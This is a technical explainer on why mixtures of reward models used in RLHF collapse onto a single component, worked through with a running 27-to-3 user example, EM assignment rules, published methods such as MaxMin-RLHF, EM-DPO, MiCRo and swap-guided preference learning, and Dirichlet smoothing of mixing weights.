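# Cluster collapse in mixtures of reward models, and the priors and reassignment rules used against it

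## What a mixture of reward models is and how it is fitted

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people like better. Developers train it on comparisons in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts a language model towards responses with high reward, using the reward model in place of the annotators. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

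A mixture of reward models uses several reward functions instead of one. It assumes that the people who supply the labels fall into a few groups with different tastes, and that nobody has recorded who belongs to which group. Training therefore has to infer the groups and their reward functions together, from the labels alone. Sometimes the mixture collapses, meaning that one reward model ends up describing nearly every user although the population contains distinct groups. Researchers have devised several remedies for collapse, but these can push the fitted model away from what the data support.

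### From comparisons to rewards

The usual bridge between rewards and labels is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $a$ and $b$, the probability that a person prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a gap of 1.39 gives 0.8, and a gap of 2.20 gives 0.9. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes no predictions. Training a reward model is then logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. The algorithm looks for the function $r$ that makes the observed choices most probable by minimising the sum of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over all comparisons, where $y^+$ is the response the annotator chose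 and $y^-$ is the other one.

The curve can also be read as a description of how annotators choose. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) assumes that each annotator has a private utility for every response and adds a random disturbance to each utility before comparing. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Under this model, even a person with definite tastes sometimes picks the response they like less, so a single label that goes against the usual answer isn't enough to tell such a slip from a difference in tastes.

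### What one model learns from people who disagree

The training loss above has no index for the annotator. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes in a review of the statistics, it assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism, although in practice they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. Most methods treat the resulting disagreement as noise, according to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026). This is reasonable for some of these differences. For example, a model can give each annotator a parameter for how closely their choices track the shared reward. A careless annotator then gets a low value, which pulls the predicted probabilities towards one half. But carelessness cannot move a probability past one half, so it cannot explain why one annotator picks A four times in five and another picks B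 four times in five.

A single model fitted to both people averages their preferences. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) derive from the loss that the best-fitting single preference probability is the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the population. *PEBS* (2026) observes that when annotators use a 0–100 scoring scale in different ways, pooling their scores fits an average rater who matches no actual individual.

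A running example illustrates the averaging. Thirty users, 27 in a majority group and three in a minority, each label the same 20 comparisons. On 18 common comparisons, users in both groups give the usual answer with probability 0.9. On the other two, which are contested, majority users pick option A with probability 0.8 and minority users with probability 0.2. The comparisons share no responses, so a reward model can set the reward gap for each one separately. All results below are expected values over populations of this kind.

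One pooled model learns the common comparisons correctly, with a probability of 0.9 and a reward gap of 2.20. On a contested comparison it learns

$$\frac{27 \times 0.8 + 3 \times 0.2}{30} = 0.74,$$

a gap of 1.05 in favour of A. The majority's own gap is 1.39 and the minority's is −1.39. So the pooled model describes the majority with slightly too little conviction and gets the minority backwards.

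Pooling the users worsens the fit much more for minority users than for majority users. The fit is measured by log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the observed labels, in units called nats. Compared with a model that knew the groups, the pooled model loses 0.02 nats for each majority user and 1.27 nats for each minority user. The total loss is 4.36 nats, of which the three minority users account for 3.82. Accuracy differs less between the groups because 18 of the 20 comparisons are common ones. The pooled model picks the user's choice on 89% of a majority user's labels and 83% of a minority user's. Knowing the groups perfectly would raise accuracy over all 600 labels only from 88.4% to 89.0%.

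The damage is plain when there are fewer common comparisons. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on two simulated groups and varied their ratio. At 1:1, the model correctly predicted 67% of one group's test labels and 70% of the other's. At 10:1, close to the ratio in the running example, it correctly predicted 72% of the majority's labels and 42% of the minority's. Accuracy that far below chance implies that the groups disagreed on much of the test set and that the model had learned the majority's preferences there.

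Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *MiCRo* that when preferences come from several groups, the loss of a single Bradley-Terry model stays above a floor whatever reward function it uses, so a larger network would not help. Part of this floor grows with the variance between the groups' preference probabilities and scales with the smallest share that any group is guaranteed to have. That part is therefore small when the minority is tiny, because a small group adds little to the total loss however badly the model fits its members' preferences.

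Averaging two groups' preferences can produce probabilities that don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula, even if each group's own preferences do. Suppose the majority prefers $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$ with probability 0.8 each, and the minority has the reverse preferences. Under the formula, the majority prefers $a$ to $c$ with probability 0.94 and the minority with probability 0.06, which averages to 0.85 at the 9:1 ratio. The averages for $a$ over $b$ and $b$ over $c$ are both 0.74, but a single reward function that matches them must give 0.89 for $a$ over $c$. No single function reproduces all three averages, so the pooled fit is a compromise between comparisons as well as between people.

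### The mixture

A mixture has $K$ reward models $r_1, \dots, r_K$. Each of them, together with the users it describes, is a component; some papers say cluster or expert. Component $k$ has a mixing weight $w_k$, the share of the user population that the model attributes to it, and the weights sum to one. The model assumes that every user belongs to exactly one component and labels all comparisons according to its reward function. If user $i$ gives $M$ labels, component $k$ assigns them the likelihood

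$$L_{ik} = \prod_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r_k(x_{im}, y^+_{im}) - r_k(x_{im}, y^-_{im})\big).$$

Nobody knows which component the user belongs to, so the probability of the user's labels under the whole mixture is the weighted sum $\sum_k w_k L_{ik}$. The fit maximises the total log-likelihood

$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k L_{ik}$$

over the $N$ users.

The product over labels sits inside the sum over components, so each component is evaluated on all 20 of a user's labels together, and weak evidence from separate labels adds up to stronger evidence about the user. Summing over components separately for each label would let a user belong to different groups in different comparisons, and the evidence would no longer accumulate.

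### Fitting by expectation-maximisation

The likelihood $\ell$ is awkward to maximise directly because it has a sum inside the logarithm. It would be easy if the groups were known, since each reward model could then train on its own users, and the groups would be easy to guess from the reward models. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between estimating the groups and training the reward models. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes the method for mixtures of Bradley-Terry models and of their extension to rankings, where statisticians used it long before RLHF. EM starts from $K$ different reward models and initial weights, often $1/K$ each, and repeats three computations.

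First come the responsibilities. The responsibility $\gamma_{ik}$ is the probability, given user $i$'s labels and the current model, that the user belongs to component $k$. Bayes' rule gives

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{w_k L_{ik}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j L_{ij}}.$$

The new mixing weights are the average responsibilities, $w_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \gamma_{ik}$. The last computation is the refit, in which every reward model trains on the labels of all users, each user counting in proportion to the responsibility:

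$$r_k \leftarrow \arg\max_{r} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma_{ik} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \sigma\big(r(x_{im}, y^+_{im}) - r(x_{im}, y^-_{im})\big).$$

This version uses soft assignment, which divides each user among the components. A round never lowers $\ell$, provided that the refit does not lower the weighted likelihood. This does not guarantee any particular final fit, and different starting points can lead to different ones.

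Hard assignment assigns each user entirely to the component with the largest responsibility $\gamma_{ik}$, and each reward model trains only on its own users. A common simplification ignores the mixing weights and assigns each user to the component with the largest likelihood $L_{ik}$, which is the same rule when the weights are equal.

Suppose that in the running example EM has already recovered the two true components, with weights 0.9 and 0.1 and the correct reward functions. The common comparisons have the same probability under both components, so they cancel in Bayes' rule, and only the two contested labels affect the result.

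| Answers on the contested pair | Majority users (expected) | Minority users (expected) | Responsibility of the minority component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A twice | 17.28 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| one A, one B | 8.64 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| B twice | 1.08 | 1.92 | 0.64 |

Even a user who answers B twice belongs to the minority with a probability of only 0.64. Each label multiplies the odds of the minority component by four, so the two labels supply 2.77 nats of evidence for it, while the mixing weights supply 2.20 nats against it. Soft assignment leaves the true model unchanged in expectation, because the responsibilities for the minority component add up to 3 users, which reproduces its weight of 0.1, and the weighted refit reproduces its probability of 0.2 for A.

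Hard assignment moves away from the true parameters. When the assignment takes the mixture weights into account, the minority component receives the three users who answered B twice, although about one of them is really a majority user. Its weight stays at 0.1, but refitting drives its probability of A towards 0 because none of its users ever answered A. The majority component is refitted to the remaining users, and its probability of A rises from 0.8 to 0.82. These errors arise because users are assigned by their labels, and the components are then fitted to those same labels as if they were a fair sample.

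Dropping the weights also causes a problem in the middle row of the table. A user with one A and one B has the same likelihood under both components, and 9.6 of the 30 users are in that position. If ties go to the minority component, it grows from 3 users to 12.6. An exact tie is unlikely in a real fit, because two trained reward models also differ by chance on the 18 common comparisons. Those chance differences then determine which component these users are assigned to.

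### Published designs

Chakraborty and colleagues use the assignment rule without weights. Their MaxMin-RLHF method first fits a mixture, then trains one language model to maximise the reward of whichever group currently fares worst. The mixture likelihood they write down includes population shares and sums over components separately for each comparison. Their algorithm instead assigns each user, with all their labels, to the component with the largest product of likelihoods, ignoring the shares. The algorithm is therefore a better guide than the written likelihood to how the method treats a small group.

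At about the same time, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, arrived at nearly the same rule from an objective without mixing weights. They take each user's log-likelihood under the component that fits that user best, and maximise the sum over users. The components share one learned representation of the text, and each adds its own short vector of coefficients, so there are fewer parameters to estimate per component. In their theory, increasing $K$ reduces the error from grouping different people together but increases the error from having less data for each component. A practical variant uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. It begins by training each component on a single user, drawn at random. PREC, a method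 for robots from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, also assigns whole users, with weights that stay fixed.

EM-DPO, introduced by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, uses full soft assignment. Every annotator has an unobserved type, and the weights start at $1/K$. Each round computes responsibilities, averages them into new weights and retrains with every annotator weighted by responsibility. The components are language models trained by DPO, and the reward is replaced by the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the model before preference training. Chidambaram and colleagues claim better theoretical guarantees than hard clustering offers. The arithmetic above supports them on one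 point, since only the soft rule leaves a correct model unchanged. They also study when the types can be recovered.

MiCRo departs furthest from the mixture defined above. Shen and colleagues attach the unobserved group to each preference pair, regardless of who labelled it, and a small network computes the mixing weights from the prompt. Instead of using the alternating steps, they train the reward models and the weight network together, minimising the mixture's negative log-likelihood by gradient descent. A second stage retrains the weight network on a small number of comparisons that come with extra context, such as a user's instructions.

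This makes sense for their data. In two of their three training sets, the competing preferences are rating dimensions such as helpfulness. Shen and colleagues turned these dimensions into separate comparisons and removed the pairs on which all dimensions agreed, which correspond to the common comparisons in the running example. But the model no longer combines evidence from labels by the same person. One B on a contested comparison raises the probability of the minority from 0.10 to 0.31, while two from the same user, if combined, would raise it to 0.64.

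| Design | What belongs to a group | Assignment | Mixing weights | What each component trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues | a user | hard, by likelihood alone | in the written likelihood only | a reward model |
| Clustering, Park and colleagues | a user | hard, by likelihood alone | none | a reward model on a shared representation, or a language model in the DPO variant |
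| EM-DPO, Chidambaram and colleagues | an annotator | soft, by weight and likelihood | average responsibility | a language model |
| MiCRo, Shen and colleagues | a preference pair | soft, implicit in the loss | output of a network, given the prompt | a reward model |

The tests of the two hard-assignment designs provide little evidence about small groups. Chakraborty and colleagues tested the mixture on 60 simulated users, split evenly between two groups, with GPT-4 as the annotators. After the fourth iteration, every user was in the right component. They used uneven ratios, up to 10:1, only in their experiments with a single reward model.

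Park and colleagues sorted five real annotators, the most active in a dataset of Reddit summaries, into two components. With an 8-billion-parameter model, clustering beat the single reward model by a statistically significant margin. But each annotator had supplied 5,373 training comparisons, far more evidence than the two informative labels per user in the running example.

*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) reports a smaller trial on the same kind of data. It divided 21 annotators into two groups using learned embeddings of the annotators, not EM. The group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, against 52.1% for one model for all the annotators. The trial is weak evidence for clustering, because the gains are about a point or less and all three models are close to chance. It is not much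 evidence against clustering either, because even perfect knowledge of the groups adds only 0.6 points in the running example.

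## How one component comes to hold every user

Collapse results from where training starts and from how little of each user's data helps show which group they belong to. It doesn't require EM to take a wrong step, since EM never lowers the likelihood.

### Forms of failure

A component is empty when it has no users or almost none. If one of two components is empty, the other is dominant, with a mixing weight close to one. Dominance alone does not prove that the fit has failed, because a perfect fit to the running example gives one component 90% of the users. The fit has collapsed when the dominant component also holds the minority users and has learned the pooled answers.

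Duplicate components have learned the same reward function. Their weights can take any values, including one half each, so a count of users per component may not reveal the duplication. Two copies of the pooled model make the same predictions as one, so they fit the data no better.

A component can also overfit by holding only one or two users and memorising their labels, including the answers they gave by accident. Unlike an empty or duplicate component, it raises the likelihood of the training data, but it describes other users in the same group poorly.

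### Common comparisons outvote contested ones

Suppose that component 1 of the running example has learned the pooled answers, while component 2 is untrained and gives every answer a probability of one half. On a contested comparison, component 1 gives A a probability of 0.74, which fits a minority user worse than a coin toss does, by an expected 0.44 nats per label. But on each common comparison component 1 does better than a coin toss by 0.37 nats, and there are 18 of those:

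$$18 \times 0.368 - 2 \times 0.445 = 5.74 \text{ nats in favour of component 1.}$$

With equal mixing weights, that gives odds of about 310 to 1. Component 2's responsibility for a minority user whose answers match the expected frequencies is therefore only 0.3%. The untrained component would fit the user better only if they had at least 15 contested comparisons alongside the 18 common ones.

Hard assignment sends this user to component 1. Component 2 gets no labels to train on, so the next round starts from the same position. A user can still be assigned to component 2 by chance, if they give enough unusual answers on the common comparisons that a coin toss fits them better. This takes five unusual answers out of 18, or six if the user also picks A twice. On average, 0.47 of the 30 users qualify, and in 62% of populations nobody does. Of those who qualify, 82% are careless majority users,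 and training on them teaches component 2 nothing about the minority.

Soft assignment does refit component 2, since an exact refit depends only on the proportions between the responsibilities. But the labels it trains on are still unrepresentative. Minority users have an average responsibility of 5.4% for component 2, far above the typical minority user's 0.3%, because a few users with many unusual answers have responsibilities close to one. Across the population, the responsibilities for component 2 add up to 0.93 users, of which the minority contributes 0.16. After the refit, component 2 predicts the usual answer on common comparisons with probability 0.74 and A on contested ones with probability 0.59, so it has become a model of careless labelling. After a second round, its responsibilities add up to only 0.75 users.

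Large reward models make collapse worse because their training usually replaces the exact refit with a limited number of gradient steps, so the overall size of the responsibilities also matters. A component with 3% of the total responsibility gets a correspondingly small gradient, unless the optimiser rescales it.

### Mixing weights count against small components

Now suppose that both components predict the common answers equally well, so that these cancel. On contested comparisons, component 1 again gives A a probability of 0.74, and component 2 gives it 0.5. The labels of a typical minority user now fit component 2 better by 0.89 nats, but mixing weights of 0.9 and 0.1 contribute $\log 9 = 2.20$ nats in favor of component 1.

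| Answers on the contested pair | Evidence for component 2 (nats) | Responsibility of component 2, equal weights | Responsibility of component 2, weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A twice | −0.78 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| one A, one B | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| B twice | 1.31 | 0.79 | 0.29 |

Under hard assignment with these weights, component 2 loses all its users in a single round, even though its weight of 0.1 is exactly the true share of the minority. When its weight is below 0.21, even a user who answers B twice goes to component 1. More contested comparisons per user would prevent this, because the weights count only once per user while each label adds evidence. With five contested comparisons instead of two, the evidence from a typical minority user would be just enough to overcome the weights.

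Soft assignment escapes this position, but slowly. The first round moves component 2's probability of A only from 0.50 to 0.49, because three quarters of the responsibility component 2 receives comes from majority users. The movement then speeds up, and after ten rounds the probability of A is 0.28 and the weight is 0.12, compared with true values of 0.2 and 0.1. EM will not reach the true values exactly from this start, because with only two contested answers per user, several combinations of the weight and the two probabilities fit the expected answers equally well.

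The update of the weights can be written as a multiplication:

$$w_k^{\text{new}} = w_k \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{L_{ik}}{\sum_j w_j L_{ij}}.$$

A component's weight grows only if its likelihood, divided by the likelihood of the whole mixture, averages more than one over the users. For a very small component that gives even odds on the contested comparisons, this average is 1.05, so its weight at first grows by about 5% per round. A weight of exactly zero stays at zero whatever data arrive later, because the component's responsibility for every user is zero. The refit then gives every label zero weight, so its reward function gets no training signal. Hard assignment routinely produces exact zeros, since a component that loses its last user has an average responsibility of zero. Under soft assignment, a weight can become extremely small but reaches zero only through rounding. Dirichlet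 prior smoothing keeps weights away from zero by adding imaginary users to the counts.

### Identical starting points

If two components start with the same reward function, every user's labels are equally likely under both, so each user's responsibilities equal the mixing weights. The mixing weights then stay the same, and both components train on the same labels in the same proportions, so they remain identical. In the running example, both learn the pooled answers in the first round and never change again. Hard assignment has to break the tie arbitrarily. If it always picks the first component, the second is empty from the start.

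Exact ties can arise when every component starts from the same pretrained language model with the same initial reward layer, but they are avoidable. Near-ties are more common. Suppose two components have equal weight, are both close to the pooled answers, and differ slightly on the contested comparisons. In the running example, this difference grows by 17% per round, because users who answer B on one contested comparison are more likely to answer B on the other. At that rate, it takes about 15 rounds to grow from 0.01 to 0.1. Differences on the common comparisons stay the same size, because answers there are unrelated to each other once the pooled probabilities are known. A training run that stops after a few rounds can therefore end with two components that have substantial weights but nearly the same reward function.

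Park and colleagues' practical variant starts each component from one randomly drawn user. This rules out an exact tie but does not guarantee one component per group. With two components and the running example's 27 to 3 split, both drawn users belong to the majority 81% of the time.

### Small components that overfit

Even a component that matches a real group of users can fail if it holds too few of them. In their work on PREC, the robotics method with hard assignment, Kim and colleagues describe how a component with few users overfits its small and possibly unrepresentative set of labels, which can disrupt the next round of assignments. In their experiments, 30 simulated users each rate 50 or 100 short stretches of robot movement as good or bad, and each user's sample is drawn separately. A component with one user can memorise that user's ratings, but they do little to predict the next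 user's ratings, most of which concern other movements.

The running example shows the size of the effect even when all users answer the same questions. Suppose component 2 holds a single minority user, and training stops when the component gives each of that user's 20 answers a probability of 0.95. A second minority user agrees with the first on a common comparison with probability 0.82 and on a contested one with probability 0.68. Each disagreement adds 3.0 nats to component 2's loss on the second user's labels. In expectation, the pooled component fits those labels better than component 2 does by 4.3 nats, although component 2 was trained on a member of the same group. Lowering component 2's confidence to the best single level, about 0.81, only reduces the gap to 1.7 nats.

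The first user's next assignment depends on which labels are used. If the training labels are used again, component 2 fits them almost perfectly, so it keeps its one user but gains no others. If fresh labels are used, the first user is in the same position as the second. The pooled component scores 4.3 nats higher, so the first user moves to it and component 2 is left empty.

Kim and colleagues argue for this mechanism, but their main experiments do not measure it directly. They report how well the clusters match the users' true preferences and how satisfied the users are with the resulting robot behaviour, but not how many users each component holds. Their remedy, the leak, trains every component a little on users assigned to other components.

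### Which causes survive fixed weights

Designs without learned mixing weights, such as MaxMin-RLHF and PREC, break the loop in which a component loses users, then weight, then more users. If the fixed weights are equal, users with one or two Bs in the table above would join component 2, which would hold 12.6 users instead of none. If the fixed weights are unequal, they still favour the larger component, but they cannot fall to zero.

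Fixing the weights leaves the other causes in place. The calculation of 5.74 nats from the common comparisons already used equal weights. Identical reward functions stay identical whatever the weights, and a component with one user overfits whether or not its weight depends on its number of users. Under hard assignment, a component with a fixed weight of one half can be as empty as one with a learned weight of zero, but the fixed-weight component can still gain users later if the other component's fit to some of them becomes bad enough.

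*PRISM* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026), for example, puts several small reward heads on one frozen language model and trains them as a mixture with fixed, equal weights. Each head predicts a reward and a standard deviation. A large standard deviation pulls the head's predicted preference towards one half and shrinks its gradient, which is meant to leave comparisons that one head cannot predict to the other heads. As a result, a head that is uncertain about every comparison receives little training.

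Zhou and colleagues computed rank correlations between the heads' preferences to see what the heads had learned. On one dataset, the heads split into opposing groups with strong negative correlations between them, so they had not all learned the same reward function. But heads that agree closely within a group may be duplicates, so eight heads in two groups may amount to little more than two components.

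### Local optima in Gaussian mixtures

The calculations above start from particular positions, but whether EM escapes from bad positions in general is an old problem in statistics. The best-studied case is the mixture of Gaussians, where each component is a bell-shaped cloud of points around a centre. Nathan Srebro conjectured that with unlimited data and equally weighted round clouds of the same width, the likelihood has no bad local maxima, meaning fits that no small change can improve but that have a much lower likelihood than the best fit.

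Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, disproved the conjecture for three or more components. Their counterexample has three groups of data centred on a line at $-R$, $R$ and $\gamma R$, with $\gamma$ very large, so the third group is far from the other two. The bad fit places one centre at 0, between the two near groups, and the other two centres together on the far group. To repair it, one of those two would have to move across the gap to the near groups. Because the weights are fixed and equal, the fitted density at the far group halves once that centre leaves. This lowers the log-likelihood by $\frac{1}{3}\log 2 = 0.23$ nats per data point, and the gain from splitting the near groups comes only when the centre reaches them. The bad fit's log-likelihood is about $R^2/3$ nats per data point below that of the best fit, and this difference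 grows without limit as $R$ increases.

Jin and colleagues showed that EM can be very likely to reach a bad optimum under a standard starting rule, which picks $M$ random data points as the centres. When groups of clouds are far enough apart, a centre that starts in one group never leaves it, so each group must start with the right number of centres. In the three-centre example, 2/9 of all draws put one centre near the two close clouds and two on the far cloud, and those runs cannot reach the best fit. Nesting such groups within groups produces mixtures on which EM fails with probability at least $1 - e^{-cM}$ for some constant $c > 0$. The number of random restarts needed therefore grows exponentially with $M$, which makes restarting impractical.

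Jin and colleagues left the two-component case open, but *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (Candocia, Varma and Davenport, 2026) cites later proofs that EM does reach the best fit there. The two-component likelihood surface that Jin and colleagues plotted, with true centres at −4 and 4, still contains two of the positions described above. In the first, both centres are at 0, the pooled mean, which is the only place besides the correct fits where the gradient is zero. EM leaves these identical components unchanged, although any small difference between them will grow. In the second, one centre is at 0 and the other is far from all the data, and the gradient is very small but not zero. This resembles an untrained component under soft assignment, which can recover in principle but may take a very long time.

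The theorem applies only partly to reward mixtures. In a population with one large group and two small, similar ones, its bad optimum would correspond to two duplicate components for the large group and one component shared by the small groups, which is not a total collapse. The equal fixed weights in the proof match the designs that assign by likelihood alone. With learned weights, all the weight on one duplicate could shift to the other without lowering the likelihood, so the 0.23-nat barrier would disappear, but that alone would not move the spare component to the group that needs it.

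The main difference is the separation between groups. Jin and colleagues need it to be so large that a centre in one group has almost no responsibility for points in another. Two contested labels per user give far too little separation for that, and in the running example soft EM drifts out of a bad position. But the separation in a reward mixture grows with the number of labels per user. With thousands of comparisons per annotator, as in Park and colleagues' data, nearly all responsibilities are close to zero or one, and a component that starts on the wrong people may stay there. More data per user therefore reduces the influence of the mixing weights and makes the starting point matter more.

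### The same failure with a continuous user variable

Some methods describe each user by a point in a continuous space instead of membership in one of $K$ groups. In variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, a network called the encoder reads a user's comparisons $D_h$ and outputs a Gaussian distribution $q(z \mid D_h)$ over a vector $z$. A second network, the decoder, computes rewards from the prompt, the response and $z$. Training maximises

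$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log P(\text{labels} \mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_h)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the user's distribution is from a standard Gaussian shared by all users. The term is zero when the encoder outputs that Gaussian regardless of the user's labels. The vector then contains only noise, and the decoder learns to ignore it, leaving a single reward model. This failure, called posterior collapse, is the continuous counterpart of a mixture in which one component holds every user.

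Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that VPL collapses on realistic text data, and claim to be the first to identify the problem in preference learning. They name two causes. Human comparisons are noisy and hard to compress into one vector, so $z$ is unreliable early in training and the decoder learns to ignore it. The decoder can also predict most labels without $z$, from the full text of the prompt and the response. This second cause closely resembles the first calculation in this section, where a model that has learned what everyone agrees on gains little more from knowing the user.

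As part of their evidence, they compare the decoder's predictions given a user's own $z$ with its predictions given random noise. In collapsed runs, the difference in log-probability stays negligible throughout training. The encoder's means and log-variances carry some signal at first, then drift to zero, where the KL term vanishes.

#### The swap test

Kim and Kim also devised a direct test of whether the encoder's output depends on a user's preferences. They swap the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's comparisons, which creates a fictitious user with the opposite tastes, and encode both users. They ran the test on Pets, a small dataset in which two simulated user types agree on the best and worst of four animals but disagree about dogs and cats. With an 8-billion-parameter base language model, VPL collapsed, and the real and fictitious users had the same mean and variance.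 With a 3-billion-parameter model, it did not collapse, and the mean changed sign after the swap while the variance stayed the same.

A similar test applies to mixtures. In the correctly fitted running example, reversing the labels of a user who answered B twice changes the minority component's responsibility for that user from 0.64 to 0.007. If the two components were duplicates, the responsibility would not change.

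#### A remedy built on the mirror pattern

Swap-guided preference learning (SPL) turns the pattern from the healthy run into a training target. If $\mu$ and $\ell$ are the mean and log-variance for a user, and $\mu'$ and $\ell'$ those for the swapped user, SPL adds a small multiple of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu')\big) + \eta\,\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell')\big)$$

to the loss, where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The first part is zero when the means point in opposite directions, and the second when the log-variances point in the same direction. An encoder that outputs the same mean for both users pays the full penalty on the first part.

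SPL also replaces the Gaussian with a more flexible distribution by passing $z$ through a short series of invertible transformations that each shift and rescale it. The shift depends only on the part of the encoder's output that changes sign under a swap, and the scale only on the part that stays the same. The decoder then uses $z$ to rescale and shift its representation of the text, so that $z$ can have a larger effect when it is more informative.

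Kim and Kim tested SPL on versions of UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses on several qualities. Each simulated user cares about one quality. UF-P-2 has two user types (helpfulness and honesty), and UF-P-4 adds two more (instruction-following and truthfulness). To detect collapse, they counted active units, the dimensions of $z$ whose mean varies noticeably across the evaluation data. The results below are for the 3-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs.

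| Dataset | KL weight $\beta$ | VPL accuracy | VPL active units | SPL accuracy | SPL active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 62.0% | 0% | 62.6% | 73% |
| UF-P-2 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 62.4% | 88% | 63.3% | 93% |
| UF-P-2 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 62.3% | 14% | 62.7% | 70% |
| UF-P-4 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 56.9% | 0% | 61.5% | 77% |
| UF-P-4 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.0% | 0% | 61.6% | 82% |
| UF-P-4 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 57.0% | 0% | 61.6% | 77% |

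With four user types, VPL collapsed at every setting, and its accuracy was 57.1%, the same as a single Bradley-Terry reward model's. SPL's accuracy was more than four points higher. Results on UF-P-4 were similar with the 8-billion-parameter model, at about 57% for VPL and 62% for SPL.

In the two-type experiments, VPL collapsed at the smallest KL weight but not at the larger ones. If the KL term were the main cause, the opposite should happen, so these results fit better with the explanation that the decoder doesn't need $z$. The share of active units is also a poor guide to whether $z$ is useful, because $z$ can vary between users without improving the decoder's predictions. At the middle setting, 88% of VPL's units were active, but its accuracy was 62.4%, compared with 62.3% for the single reward model.

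Kim and Kim's ablations, which removed parts of SPL, also indicate that the remedy works as a combination and that the swap penalty's contribution depends on the base model. With the smaller model on UF-P-4, dropping the swap penalty lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%, while active units fell only from 82% to 79%. With the larger model, dropping it made almost no difference to accuracy as long as the other two parts remained (62.1% against 62.2%). The penalty alone did not prevent collapse in the larger model. The flexible distribution alone reached 59.1% accuracy with 11% active units, and adding the penalty raised these figures to 62.1% and 94%.

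#### Whether scarce labels cause the collapse

Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) encountered posterior collapse in federated learning, where the labels stay on users' devices and the devices share only model updates. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, they attribute this to the small number of labels on each device. The prediction term of the objective grows with the number of labels, but the KL term does not, so the KL term dominates when labels are few. Mixing weights have the same effect in a mixture, because they contribute 2.20 nats however many labels the user has given.

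Koo and colleagues add a correction computed from $z$ to the preference scores of a frozen language model. They observe that if the frozen model already predicts the choices well, the correction receives little gradient and $z$ stays uninformative. For one such model, Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion parameters, they randomly removed the frozen model's scores half of the time during training, so that the predictions then depended on $z$ alone. They did not need this for the other model, Gemma-2B.

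Kim and Kim's test with fewer labels does not support scarcity as a general explanation. They cut the comparisons per user from a maximum of eight to between two and four. On UF-P-4, VPL's share of active units then rose from zero to 31%, so the collapse was less complete by this measure. Personalisation was no better, however. VPL's accuracy was 56.9%, the same as the single reward model's, and SPL reached only 58.1%. This result is compatible with Koo and colleagues' finding, since they also split the training data between devices, while Kim and Kim trained one encoder on all users together.

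## Dirichlet prior smoothing of the mixing weights

When a component loses users, its mixing weight shrinks, which can make it lose more users. Dirichlet prior smoothing weakens this loop by adding the same number of imaginary users to every component before computing the weights. The change takes one line of code in a method that learns its mixing weights, such as EM-DPO. It does not apply to methods that ignore the weights, such as MaxMin-RLHF.

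### The smoothed update

A prior is a probability distribution over a model's parameters that describes which values are plausible before any data arrive. Mixing weights are $K$ positive numbers that sum to one, and the usual prior for such numbers is the symmetric Dirichlet distribution, with density

$$p(w) = \frac{\Gamma(K\alpha)}{\Gamma(\alpha)^K} \prod_{k=1}^{K} w_k^{\alpha-1}.$$

The fraction only makes the density integrate to one. The parameter $\alpha$ controls whether the prior favours equal or unequal weights. At $\alpha = 1$ all combinations of weights have the same density, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 the prior concentrates on combinations in which some weights are almost zero (Malsiner-Walli, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Grün, 2026, *CliPS*). Values above 1 favour equal weights. With two components, an even split has 2.8 times the density of a 9:1 split at $\alpha = 2$, and about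 27,000 times at $\alpha = 11$.

EM with this prior maximises the log-likelihood plus the logarithm of the prior, which, apart from a constant, is

$$\ell + (\alpha - 1)\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log w_k.$$

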